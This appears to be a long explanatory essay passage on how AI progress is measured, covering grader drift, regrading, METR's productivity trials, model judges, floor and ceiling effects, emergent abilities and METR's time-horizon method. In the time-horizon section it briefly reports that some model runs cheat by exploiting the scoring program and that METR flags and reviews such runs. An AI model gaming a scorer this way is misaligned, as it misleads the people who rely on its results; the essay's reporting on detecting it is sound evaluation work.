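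Contrast would distort the marks of a series of improving models. Suppose four successive models draw pelicans worth 3, 3.5, 4 and 4 points, and the grader adds 40% of the difference from the previous drawing to each mark. The marks would be 3, 3.7, 4.2 and 4.0. The first improvement would look too large, the second would look right, and the last model would seem worse than its predecessor although the two are equally good. Under assimilation, if the grader subtracted 40% of the difference instead, the marks would be 3, 3.3, 3.8 and 4.0, and progress would seem to continue after it had stopped.

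Launch publicity may also affect results, though none of these studies tested this. A grader who has just read that a model is a breakthrough may judge an ambiguous drawing generously, or may expect so much that a good drawing disappoints. Expectation can also change how many tries a model gets. If a famous model produces a bad drawing, the tester may suspect a glitch and run it again, giving it a second chance at a good result that an obscure model might not get.

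### Standards that form during grading

Sometimes the list of things the grader looks for changes. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) named this "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* They watched nine people who build products with language models use a tool called EvalGen to set up automatic checks on a model's answers. The model's usual task was to pick out the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets.

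Participants needed criteria to grade the answers, but they worked out many of those criteria by grading. Some added criteria after seeing kinds of mistakes they had not thought of, and others reinterpreted the ones they had. Two participants first rejected any answer that included something other than a proper noun, but later wanted to accept answers in which most of the entities were proper nouns. Another, who had to decide whether a model could take "Nike" from the hashtag #Nike, said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." One gave bad grades to answers they didn't think were bad, to be consistent with their earlier grades.

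This was a small study of single sessions, but *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also found people refining and adding criteria after seeing the output. It questions how much of this is a real change in their standards and how much is a reaction to the particular outputs they were grading.

In a series that runs for years, the grader's criteria are likely to change. In 2024, a grader might have asked only whether the drawing showed a bird on something with two wheels. Once every model can draw that, the same grader starts to notice whether the frame could hold together. The new criterion is sensible, and it would have been of little use earlier, when few drawings had a frame worth examining. But if an early drawing scored 4 out of 5 for "recognisable" and a later one scores 4 out of 5 for "well constructed", it would be a mistake to conclude that nothing has improved.

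### How regrading reveals the drift

Suppose a grader marks one model's pelican drawings each year on a scale from 1 to 5. The drawings improve by half a point a year, but the grader also becomes stricter and would mark the same drawing half a point lower each year. The marks therefore stay the same even though the drawings improve.

| Year of drawing | Quality by the 2024 standard | Added severity that year | Mark given that year | Mark when regraded in 2026 |
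|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 2025 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 2026 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The original marks show no improvement in the models over two years. In 2026, the grader shuffles all the saved drawings, hides the names and dates, and marks everything again in one sitting. The grader now applies the same standard to every drawing, so the half-point gains appear. The 2024 pelican's mark falls from 3.0 to 2.0 although the drawing has not changed, so the grader must have become one point stricter.

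One drawing a year is again too few to show this reliably. If marks for the same model's drawings have a standard deviation of half a point, then with 20 drawings from each year, the standard error of the difference between the yearly averages is about 0.16, small enough to detect a half-point gain clearly.

Hiding the dates matters because a grader who knows that a drawing is old may expect it to be bad. Shuffling the drawings spreads contrast effects over all the years. Neither works perfectly, since Willison can often guess from the style which model made a drawing, and a regular tester may remember the old pictures. Regrading also measures the trend only by the grader's current criteria. If the grader now cares mainly about bicycle frames, the new marks will reflect improvements in the frames and may miss an earlier improvement in the birds.

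National tests use the same method. Scorers for the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests American schoolchildren, regrade a pool of answers from a previous assessment to check that the grading standard has not changed. In 2020, for instance, they regraded nine-year-olds' reading answers from 2012, according to *Score Range and Percentage of Exact Agreement for the Constructed-Response Items* from NCES, the government statistics agency that publishes the results. Under NCES's tolerance for answers worth two or three points, agreement between the old and new scores should be within 8 percent of the agreement between two scorers in the original grading.

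The choice of which old work to regrade matters too. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (2022) warns that simple statistics from regrading can be badly misleading unless the analyst reweights them. An informal tester can easily create a similar problem by saving only the drawings that got the best marks. Regression to the mean would then lower those marks on regrading, even if the grader is no stricter than before.

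### Judging one's own productivity

Many people informally test a new model on their own work and report that it makes them twice as fast. A grader can go back to a saved drawing, but nobody can do the same afternoon's work both with and without AI, so the comparison depends on a guess about how long the work would otherwise have taken.

A randomised trial can replace that guess with a measurement. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran one at METR with 16 programmers and 246 tasks. The tasks were real work on large software projects that the programmers had contributed to for five years on average. After a programmer described a task, a simulated coin toss usually decided whether they could use AI for it. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

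Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts in economics had predicted a 39% reduction, and those in machine learning had predicted 38%.

The times the programmers had recorded for each task contradicted their overall impression. It is fairly easy to write down how long a task took, but harder to compare two sets of tasks from memory.

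Becker and colleagues measured the slowdown with tools from early 2025, so it doesn't predict the effect of current ones. They warned that later models might speed up the same programmers on the same projects. The study still shows that experienced people can misjudge even the direction of an effect on their own work.

Programmers don't always overestimate how much AI helps them. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) cites an earlier trial in which programmers wrote a small, self-contained program 56% faster with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, but estimated their gain at about 35%. Across the literature, though, impressions tend to be more positive than measurements. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026) counted the findings on productivity in 27 papers about AI coding assistants. Of the 90 findings based on developers' perceptions, 71.1%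 were positive, compared with 54.5% of the 77 based on objective measures. The comparison is exploratory, because many papers contributed several findings and the two kinds of measure often covered different things.

Starting in August 2025, METR tried to update its trial with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. The returning programmers took 18% less time when they could use AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). But METR (2026) announced in February that these figures were unreliable and probably understated the time saved. More programmers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Others ran several AI agents at once while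 doing something else, so they could hardly say how long each task took.

Leaving a few tasks out of a study can hide most of the time AI saves. Suppose a programmer has nine tasks that each take 2 hours without AI and 1.8 hours with it, and a tenth that takes 20 hours without AI and 2 hours with it. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 18.2, a saving of 52%. If the programmer leaves out the tenth task, the measured saving is 10%. One participant described avoiding this kind of task.

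A reanalysis supports METR's concern. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a time saving of 6% over the whole sample and 12% on tasks where the programmers had expected AI to help substantially. If the tasks they held back were also ones where they expected substantial help, the trial missed some of the largest savings. METR thinks AI was probably speeding programmers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

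As trials become harder to run, researchers may have to rely more on surveys. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. Their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast, but their median estimates of how much it increased the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks that would not otherwise have been worth doing, such as making an attractive dashboard for data that hardly anyone needs to see.

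The same people estimated the value multiplier at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026. The increase may not reflect a real trend, because each person gave both numbers in one sitting and the March 2025 figure is a remembered guess. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. Knowing about the earlier trial may have made them more realistic, or they may have overcorrected for it.

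### Using a model as the judge

A tester can avoid some of these problems by using a language model as the judge. The judge can grade every saved drawing in an hour, under the same instructions and without getting tired. If the tester submits each drawing in a separate conversation, the judge has no previous drawing to compare it with. The tester can also withhold the name of the model that made the drawing. Willison's 500 comparisons cost only 18 cents in total.

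But Shankar and colleagues say that model judges inherit the problems of the models they grade, and can be very sensitive to small changes in the wording of their instructions. They also cite research in which models choosing the best of several answers favoured certain positions in the list. If a judge picks the first of two equally good drawings 60% of the time and the new model's drawing always comes first, the new model gains about 70 Elo points from its position alone. Showing each pair in both orders cancels out this advantage on average.

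A judge may also share the mistakes of the model it grades. Shankar and colleagues recall a paper claiming that GPT-4 could ace the exams for a computer science degree at MIT. Critics rebutted it within hours, partly because GPT-4 had graded its own answers. Castillo's experiment had a weaker version of this problem, because its judge came from the same company as one of the competing models.

One remedy is to check the judge against a person's grades. In EvalGen, the user marks a sample of outputs as good or bad, and the tool looks for grading instructions that match those marks. It measures the share of bad outputs the judge rejects and the share of good ones it wrongly rejects. If the user dislikes 8 drawings out of 20 and likes 12, a judge that rejects 6 of the bad ones and 3 of the good ones catches 75% of the failures but wrongly rejects 25% of the good drawings. This check depends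 on the person marking consistently. When Shankar and colleagues asked the nine participants whether the finished checks matched their grades, the ratings ranged from 1 to 6 out of 7, mainly because people were still unsure of their own criteria. Letting the judge set the criteria may not help, since *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* warns that a model that sets criteria after seeing the outputs may treat flawed outputs as its standard.

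Switching to a better judge can also hide progress. If the old judge gave last year's drawing 3.5, a new judge that is half a point stricter could give this year's better drawing 3.5 too. The human grader's changing standard hid improvement in the same way, but here the standard changes in a single day. The new judge may also reward different qualities, such as correct frames instead of rich detail, in which case no single correction can convert old scores to new ones. Keeping the old judge avoids this sudden change, but its company may alter or withdraw it, and it may not be able to distinguish between two very good drawings.

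The tester therefore has to regrade the entire saved series with the new judge and discard the old marks, or at least not mix the two. Jahani and colleagues took a similar precaution when they replayed the prompts several weeks later. They generated new images for every combination of prompt and model at the same time, in case the models had changed since the first run. They also repeated the analysis with DreamSim, a similarity measure that follows human perception more closely than CLIP, and got consistent results.

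## What happens when a task is too hard or too easy

Even if the grading standard never changes, a task that every model fails or every model passes can't be used to rank them. A task separates models only while their abilities are close to its difficulty. Because models keep improving, a fixed task is useful only for a limited time, which can be roughly estimated with the item response formula.

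### How much a single run reveals

In that formula, a model of ability θ passes a task of difficulty b and discrimination a with probability P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))). A run is informative if a small difference in ability makes a large difference to P, and that difference is aP(1 − P) per unit of ability. Luck works against it, since a single pass or fail has a variance of P(1 − P). Psychometricians square the first quantity and divide it by the second to get the item information:

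[aP(1 − P)]² / [P(1 − P)] = a²P(1 − P)

With a = 2, the information from one run is 1 for a model that passes half the time and 0.19 for one that passes 95% of the time. The standard error of an estimate of θ from n runs is about 1/√(n × information). Reducing the standard error to 0.5 takes 4 runs at a pass rate of 50%, 21 at 95% and about 100 at 99%.

If ability rises by a quarter of a unit, a model that passed 50% of the time will now pass 62%, a change that a patient tester could detect. The same increase would raise a 95% pass rate to only 97%, which hardly anyone would notice.

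### The passing window

A model passes 10% of the time when a(θ − b) = −ln 9, and 90% of the time when a(θ − b) = ln 9. To get from one to the other, ability has to rise by

2 ln 9 / a ≈ 4.39 / a

With a = 2, this passing window is 2.2 units wide. If the best available model gains 0.25 units a month, it crosses the window in about nine months. The table shows such a task over two years.

| Month | Ability minus difficulty | Pass rate | Change over six months | Information per run |
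|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.0 | 0.2% | | 0.01 |
| 6 | −1.5 | 4.7% | +4.5 points | 0.18 |
| 12 | 0 | 50% | +45.3 points | 1.00 |
| 18 | +1.5 | 95.3% | +45.3 points | 0.18 |
| 24 | +3.0 | 99.8% | +4.5 points | 0.01 |

Ability rises by the same 1.5 units every half-year, but someone who watched only this task would report stagnation, then a breakthrough, then stagnation again. The flat stretch at the start is a floor effect, in which nearly every attempt fails, and the one at the end is a ceiling effect. A more discriminating task gives the tester more information, but for a shorter time. With a = 4 the window lasts less than four and a half months, whereas with a = 0.5 it lasts almost three years.

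Willison ran into a floor effect in May 2026, when he tested how compressing a model affects its drawing. He gave the pelican prompt to 21 compressed versions of a small IBM model, Granite 4.1 3B, with files from 1.2 to 6.34 gigabytes. He found no pattern because the drawings were "all pretty terrible" (*155 posts tagged “pelican-riding-a-bicycle”*), and one of the smallest files produced the best bicycle. Compression may well have damaged the model, but the test couldn't show this because the task was too hard for the model at every size. Willison plans to try again with a model that draws better.

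Formal benchmarks go through the same stages, as Lee (2026) describes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. On MMLU, where guessing earns 25%, GPT-2 scored 32.4%, GPT-3 43.9%, GPT-4 86.4% and GPT-4.1 90.2%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. Leading models since 2024 have all scored between 88% and 93%, and companies have stopped reporting the results. METR's suite of timed software tasks was also close to its upper limit by April 2026.

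### How the otter and pelican tests wore out

In November 2025, Mollick said the otter test might be saturated. He moved on to a harder prompt, in which otter scientists explain the test at a whiteboard and use a wall full of photos to show that AI has passed it. *What's Wrong with This Picture?* compares four pictures made from this prompt. Mollick had praised one of them for having no major misspellings, but the text under its wifi symbol read "Wi WiFi", so the difference between a very good result and a perfect one was a repeated syllable.

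By April 2026, Mollick was asking for a gallery of otters painted in the styles of Klimt, Rothko, Matisse and others, with a readable label under each (*Sign of the future*, One Useful Thing). These requests test lettering and knowledge of painters at least as much as the original scene. He also wrote that it was getting harder to show each generation's improvement quickly, because arithmetic and counting the letters in words, which older models got wrong, had become trivial.

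Willison's view of his test changed within a week. On 13 November 2025 he wrote that even the best models' pelicans looked "laughably awful". Five days later Gemini 3 Pro drew one he thought excellent, and he decided that the prompt was "a little bit too basic" (Willison, 2025, *Trying out Gemini 3 Pro with audio transcription*). In his second version, which has 60 words instead of nine, he asks for a California brown pelican in full breeding plumage, with a large pouch and visible feathers, clearly pedalling a bicycle that has spokes and a correctly shaped frame. He tried it on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and none of their drawings seemed to reflect the fact that the bird isn't actually brown.

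Willison said he would use the new, longer prompt from then on, but it never replaced the short one. *148 posts tagged “pelican-riding-a-bicycle”* shows that he ran both on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max the next day, then in December gave new models from DeepSeek and Mistral only the short one. The long prompt could still reveal mistakes by a model that had mastered the short one. In February, he called Gemini 3 Deep Think's answer to the short prompt perhaps the best he had seen, but its answer to the long prompt had an inflated, bright red throat. The model described the bird as a mix between a pelican and a frigatebird (Willison, 2026, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*). A week later, Gemini 3.1 Pro's code included comments about the colours of breeding plumage, but the bird that Willison published was still brown.

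By autumn Willison was publishing answers to the short prompt again. In November 2026 he wrote in *242 posts tagged “llm-release”* that "Gemini pelicans have all been great for a while now", so he also gave Gemini 4 Carbon the prompt about Yonkers turning into a giant robot.

The short prompt had become too easy for only some models. In December 2025, Mistral's Devstral 2 drew a bicycle that reminded Willison of a Cybertruck, and a smaller model in the same family put the bird on something like a child's cart. In June 2026, Claude Sonnet 5 misidentified the pelican it had drawn as a goose. A task that is useless for comparing the leading models may remain useful for several more years for comparing small models that run on a laptop.

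### Why a new prompt starts a new series

Suppose an old model passes the short prompt 90% of the time and a new model passes the long one 50% of the time. The new model could be better but have a much harder task, or it could be slightly worse. If the tester also runs the old model on the long prompt and it passes 10% of the time, the tester can use the formula to calculate the differences in difficulty and ability. With a = 2 for both prompts, the long prompt is 2.2 units harder and the new model is 1.1 units better.

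The tester needs to make this link while both prompts are still informative for some model. If the old model never passes the long prompt, the tester learns only that the gap is large.

The long prompt also changes what the drawing measures. With the short prompt, the model has to include spokes without being told to, and GPT-5.1 left them out at its default setting. The long prompt specifies them, so it is easier in that respect. It is harder because it requires knowledge of birds and attention to a list of instructions. A model could improve a lot on one prompt and hardly at all on the other.

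Mollick and Willison have both sometimes gone back to test older models. For the launch of GPT-5.5, Mollick introduced a new task, a 3D simulation of a harbour town from 3000 BCE to 3000 AD, and gave it to models as old as OpenAI's o3, released a year earlier. In the examples published in One Useful Thing, only GPT-5.5 Pro made a town that evolved, while the others only swapped in new buildings. When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, Willison generated new pelican images with its predecessor, Kimi K3, at the same three reasoning levels.

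Such reruns are possible only while the old model is available. OpenAI announced in November 2025 that ChatGPT users would lose GPT-5 Pro 90 days after its successor arrived, which Willison thought was pretty fast. Someone who waits until the old task clearly no longer distinguishes between models may have lost access to the models needed for the comparison. With an open-weights model, anyone can keep a copy and rerun it for as long as they like.

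### An order without distances

Most people would rank the five stages of Mollick's Midjourney otters in the same order, but it is much harder to say how far apart they are. Here are two invented ways to score them out of ten.

| Midjourney otter | Is it recognisably an otter on a plane? | Could it pass for a photograph? |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2022, melted fur | 0 | 0 |
| Late 2022, visible otter, too many fingers | 6 | 1 |
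| 2023, photorealistic otter, strange keyboard | 8 | 3 |
| 2024, better lighting and positioning | 9 | 6 |
| 2025, excellent photorealism | 10 | 10 |

Scores in the first column rise by 6, 2, 1 and 1 points, so progress seems to have slowed sharply after 2022. Scores in the second rise by 1, 2, 3 and 4, so progress seems to be accelerating. Neither grader has made a mistake, and both rank the pictures in the same order.

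The psychologist S. S. Stevens called this kind of scale ordinal in 1946. An ordinal scale gives only an order, whereas on an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, equal differences in the numbers stand for equal differences in the thing measured. Slopes and accelerations need an interval scale and, strictly, so do averages. If one generator produces two pictures at the level of late 2022, and another produces one of melted fur and one at the level of 2023, the first generator has the higher average in the first column (6 to 4) but the lower average in the second (1 to 1.5).

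Counting something in the picture, such as the bicycle's spokes, doesn't solve this. Spokes come in equal units, but a drawing with eight isn't twice as good as one with four. Willison thought GPT-5.1's pelicans looked like a step backwards from GPT-5's, partly because their bicycles had fewer spokes. GPT-5.1 drew no spokes at its default setting and four per wheel at its high setting.

Elo ratings like those Willison computed in 2025 have a more definite meaning, because a gap of 400 points means the odds are ten to one that the judge prefers the higher-rated drawing. But they measure how reliably a judge can tell two drawings apart. If the judge always prefers the visible otter to the melted fur, the gap between their ratings has no upper limit, and the same is true of any later improvement that is obvious enough.

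Even a formal benchmark cannot reliably measure how far apart two models are in ability when their scores are near the floor or ceiling. The MMLU score rose by 11.5 points from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and by 3.8 from GPT-4 to GPT-4.1. If the floor is 25% and the ceiling 93%, the logistic formula with a = 1 converts these into ability gains of 1.15 and 0.92 units, which are much closer than the score gains. If the ceiling is 92%, the second ability gain becomes 1.20, larger than the first.

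Mollick wrote in One Useful Thing that with each release "something that was impossible becomes easy, while the size of the leaps grows". Steady progress would look like the first half of that claim to someone with many tasks to try, since at any time a few of them would be going from too hard to too easy. The leaps may be growing too, but his tests can't measure their size.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

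Researchers had a similar argument about what happens as models get larger. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and models above a certain size did much better. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it. The jumps worried people who study AI risk, because testing small models seemed to give no warning of what the next size up could do.

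Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that all-or-nothing scoring had created many of the jumps. If a model gets each part of an answer right with probability p, and the parts are independent, it gets an answer with L parts entirely right with probability

p^L

A strict grader might pass a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle only if it has a sound frame, feet on the pedals, a leg on each side, a proper beak and a pouch. A model that gets each of these five features right 50% of the time, independently of the others, passes 3% of the time. At 70% per feature it passes 17% of the time, at 90% it passes 59%, and at 99% it passes 95%. Steady improvement on each feature therefore looks like a sudden jump in the ability to draw the whole picture.

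When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored arithmetic answers from the GPT-3 family by how many symbols were wrong, the sudden jumps became gradual improvements. With larger test sets, they also found that the smaller models were right more often than chance, but too rarely to be detected with a small test. In the BIG-Bench collection of tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules that give no partial credit.

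Wei answered that partial credit often misses the point, because someone who asks for a sum wants the right number, not one that is nearly right. Later experiments partly supported both sides. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Shengding Hu and colleagues, 2024) measured tiny success rates by letting models attempt a task many times. It found predictable growth well before the apparent jump, but on some tasks the growth sped up more than the usual formulas allow. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, 2024) found that on some benchmarks performance stayed at chance until a model's average error in predicting text fell below a certain level. This held even with scores that give partial credit, so scoring can't explain every jump.

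A sudden first success on a fixed task could therefore reflect either gradual improvement or an abrupt jump in capability. Someone who runs one pass-or-fail task once on each model would see the same result in both cases.

### In defence of threshold tasks

Some thresholds matter even when the ability behind them grew gradually. Willison says that in November 2025 coding agents went "from often-work to mostly-work", and he could use them every day without spending most of his time fixing their mistakes. If a job has ten steps and any error spoils it, raising the success rate per step from 90% to 98% raises the success rate for the whole job from 35% to 82%. That jump matters to a user who needs the whole job done, but it doesn't measure how much the model changed.

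The dates in Mollick's impossibility list are useful for this reason, but they depend on how often the person keeping the list tries each task. In the table's example, someone who tries the newest model once a month has a 73% chance of seeing a first pass before the pass rate reaches 50%. Someone who tries five times a month has an 80% chance of seeing one by the time the rate is only 12%. Giving the number of tries beside each date avoids most of the confusion.

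A task stays useful for longer if it is graded on quality rather than pass or fail. Suppose a grader checks whether the drawing is a recognisable pelican on a bicycle (difficulty 0), whether the frame is sound (difficulty 2) and whether the plumage is right (difficulty 4), each with a = 2. If models improve by 0.25 units a month, they would take about 25 months to go from a 10% chance of meeting the first criterion to a 90% chance of meeting the last, compared with about nine months for any single criterion. Separate tasks of rising difficulty would have a similar effect.

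All nine drawings in the Gemini 4 pelican grid from November 2026 show a recognisable pelican on a bicycle, so all nine would have passed a pass/fail test. Willison could still rank Carbon above Neon and Neon above Hydrogen. At the low setting, Carbon's bird had a cap, a scarf and a basket by a seaside railing, while Hydrogen's rode a thin-framed bicycle along a single green line. Willison recorded that Carbon used 9,153 tokens for its drawing and Hydrogen used 2,996, so part of what looks like greater skill may be greater length.

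Grading quality also stops being informative once the remaining differences are matters of taste. In *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on my laptop drew me a better pelican*, Willison (2026) preferred Qwen's drawing of a flamingo on a unicycle to Claude Opus 4.7's, which was competent but "slightly dull". The spokes in Qwen's drawing were too long, but the flamingo had sunglasses, a bow tie and what looked like a cigarette. Willison chose it partly because he liked a comment in the code about the sunglasses.

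## How time-horizon studies turn many tasks into a trend

A tester can keep up with improving models by using many tasks of very different difficulty, so that some are always near the limit of what the newest model can do. METR, which also ran the trials of programmers' productivity, does this with tasks that range from questions that take a person a second to software projects that take more than 20 hours. From the results it estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model should succeed half the time. People use METR's chart of these horizons to argue about how fast models are improving, which is what informal tests show least well.

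### From tasks to a trend line

Kwa and colleagues introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* in March 2025. In a blog post of the same title, METR gave a reason for measuring difficulty by task length: AI agents often seemed to fail because they couldn't string many actions together, even when they had the skill for each step.

METR starts by choosing tasks. For most of 2026, it based its estimates on 228 tasks from three collections. SWAA has 66 single-step tasks that take a person seconds, HCAST has 157 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and RE-Bench has five long tasks in AI research. Every task is self-contained, and a program can score the result. Many tasks resemble each other, so METR sorts them into about 80 families and divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts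 as much as four unrelated tasks.

Next, METR times paid professionals with about five years' experience as they do the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours give two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the tasks have no valid timing, often because too few people succeeded, and that METR uses an expert's estimate for those.

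METR then tries a new model on a small separate set of tasks to choose a suitable harness. It runs the model on each task in the main suite, typically six to eight times. Language models and keyword searches flag runs that may have cheated, for example by exploiting the scoring program, and several people review the flagged runs and correct the scores. This review matters because the highest scores may come from runs that broke the rules, as in the flight-delay experiment. The whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks per model.

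For each model, METR fits a curve to the results:

P = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

Here P is the chance of success, t is the task's human time and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the part in brackets is zero and P is one half. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the logistic item curve with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty, except that β varies by model instead of by task. Human times also fix the difficulties in advance, so the scale has a unit people understand and doesn't shift when a new model arrives.

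With h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, the curve gives these chances:

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 3 hours | 70% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 48 hours | 30% |

Solving the formula for t gives the task length at which a model succeeds with any other probability. For 80%, it is

80% horizon = h(1/4)^(1/β)

In this example, (1/4)^(1/0.6) is about 0.099, so the 80% horizon is 1.2 hours. These values are close to METR's for Claude Opus 4.6. Raising this model's success rate from 50% to 80% requires giving it tasks about a tenth as long.

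Finally, METR plots log h against the release dates of the leading models and fits a straight line. A straight line on this scale means that the horizon doubles at regular intervals. For example, a rise from one hour to eight hours in a year is three doublings, or one every four months. Nguyen and Fithian point out that release dates play no part in estimating the horizons, so the steady growth is not built into the method.

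### Three versions of the measurement

Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks and found that the leading models' time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In early 2026 METR moved to a new suite, Time Horizon 1.1, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and revising 53. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31.

METR reran 14 models on the new suite. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The estimated doubling times changed too, as METR reported:

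| Models released | Doubling time, first suite | Doubling time, suite 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days, using the first suite's estimates for the oldest models |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty and so measure a slightly different trend. Willison faced the same problem when he wrote a longer pelican prompt. METR dealt with it by running old models on the new tasks, but it could not run all 33 of its earlier models, partly because some were no longer available.

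METR also changed the software it uses to run the models. To check the effect, it ran five models on the old tasks in both systems. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in the old system, and GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes in the old system and 6.0 minutes in the new one. Someone who switches from a chat window to a coding tool between two runs of the same task could introduce a similar difference without noticing.

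The third version, published on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and some open-ended ones that call for judgment, on which models did worse. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The same report gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase in a year, compared with about 3.3 times for doubling every seven months.

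### How uncertain one model's horizon is

METR's estimates have many of the same problems as informal tests, but METR has measured how much difference most of them make. To get a confidence interval, it repeatedly resamples the task families, tasks and runs at random and refits the curve. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is about 12 times the lower, or 3.6 doublings, which is more than a year of progress if the time horizon doubles every four months.

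Cotra, who works at METR, says the interval is wide because the suite has few very long tasks, the times humans need for them are often guesses, and the best models are close to the suite's ceiling. METR acknowledged the ceiling in May 2026, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos to the chart. From then on, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite.

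Failing a few very easy tasks can raise a very capable model's headline figure, its 50% time horizon. The suite has no task longer than 30 hours, so the fit for such a model relies heavily on how it does on shorter ones. The curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so a few failures there make it flatter, and a flatter curve takes longer to fall to 50%. When METR refitted the curve as if Opus 4.6 had passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours.

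METR's software contained a mistake with a similar effect. Until 3 March 2026, the fit penalized steep slopes, a common way to keep a curve from following noise too closely, and this flattened every curve. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Other reasonable choices of curve lower them by up to 35%. In METR's comparison, the version that best predicted unseen results gave every model the same slope.

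Task selection has an even larger effect. About 15% of the tasks are public, including all five from RE-Bench. Leaving out the public tasks changes the 50% horizon by only 5% to 10% for most models, but for Opus 4.6 it cuts the horizon by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The difference comes almost entirely from RE-Bench. Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one RE-Bench task where Opus 4.5 never had, and on another the success rate rose from 25% to 100%.

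METR suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can matter. RE-Bench tasks require models to optimise something, such as a program's speed, and Opus 4.6 seems to be unusually good at such work. Contamination could also produce such a drop, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised RE-Bench. The private tasks are not matched to the public ones in type, so the comparison can't separate the effect of familiarity from that of skill at optimisation. It does show that even a suite of 228 tasks can have the same problem as a single pelican prompt when only a handful of the tasks still challenge the best model.

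The human times add further noise. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of experts' estimates are within a factor of four. The times for the tasks that appear longest are probably overestimates, because a task is more likely to appear among the longest if its time was overestimated. METR tried to correct for this by adding more noise to the times, measuring how the horizon changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. The correction lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by roughly 25% to 40%, though METR does not trust the method enough to rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

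In a note that METR (2026) published in January, Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's main authors, wrote that he had "no idea" whether the true value for Claude Opus 4.5, estimated at 4 hours 49 minutes, was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Comparisons between models are a little more precise because the models attempt the same tasks, so an unusual selection of tasks tends to shift all the estimates in the same direction. Kwa still sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% better than the previous best.

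### Tasks that a model always passes or always fails

A 50% horizon of two hours could mean that a model passes half of all two-hour tasks every time, or that it has an even chance on each of them. METR found a mix of the two for GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had varying results on the rest.

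If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of passing each of these tasks, all six runs on a task would have the same result only 3% of the time (2 × 0.5⁶). Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the whole suite, using results from 26 models. A fitted curve that treats runs as independent predicts that a model's runs on a task will be all passes or all failures in about 60% of cases, but the actual figure was 83%. Their statistical model therefore gives repeated runs less weight, because the first run already provides much of the same information.

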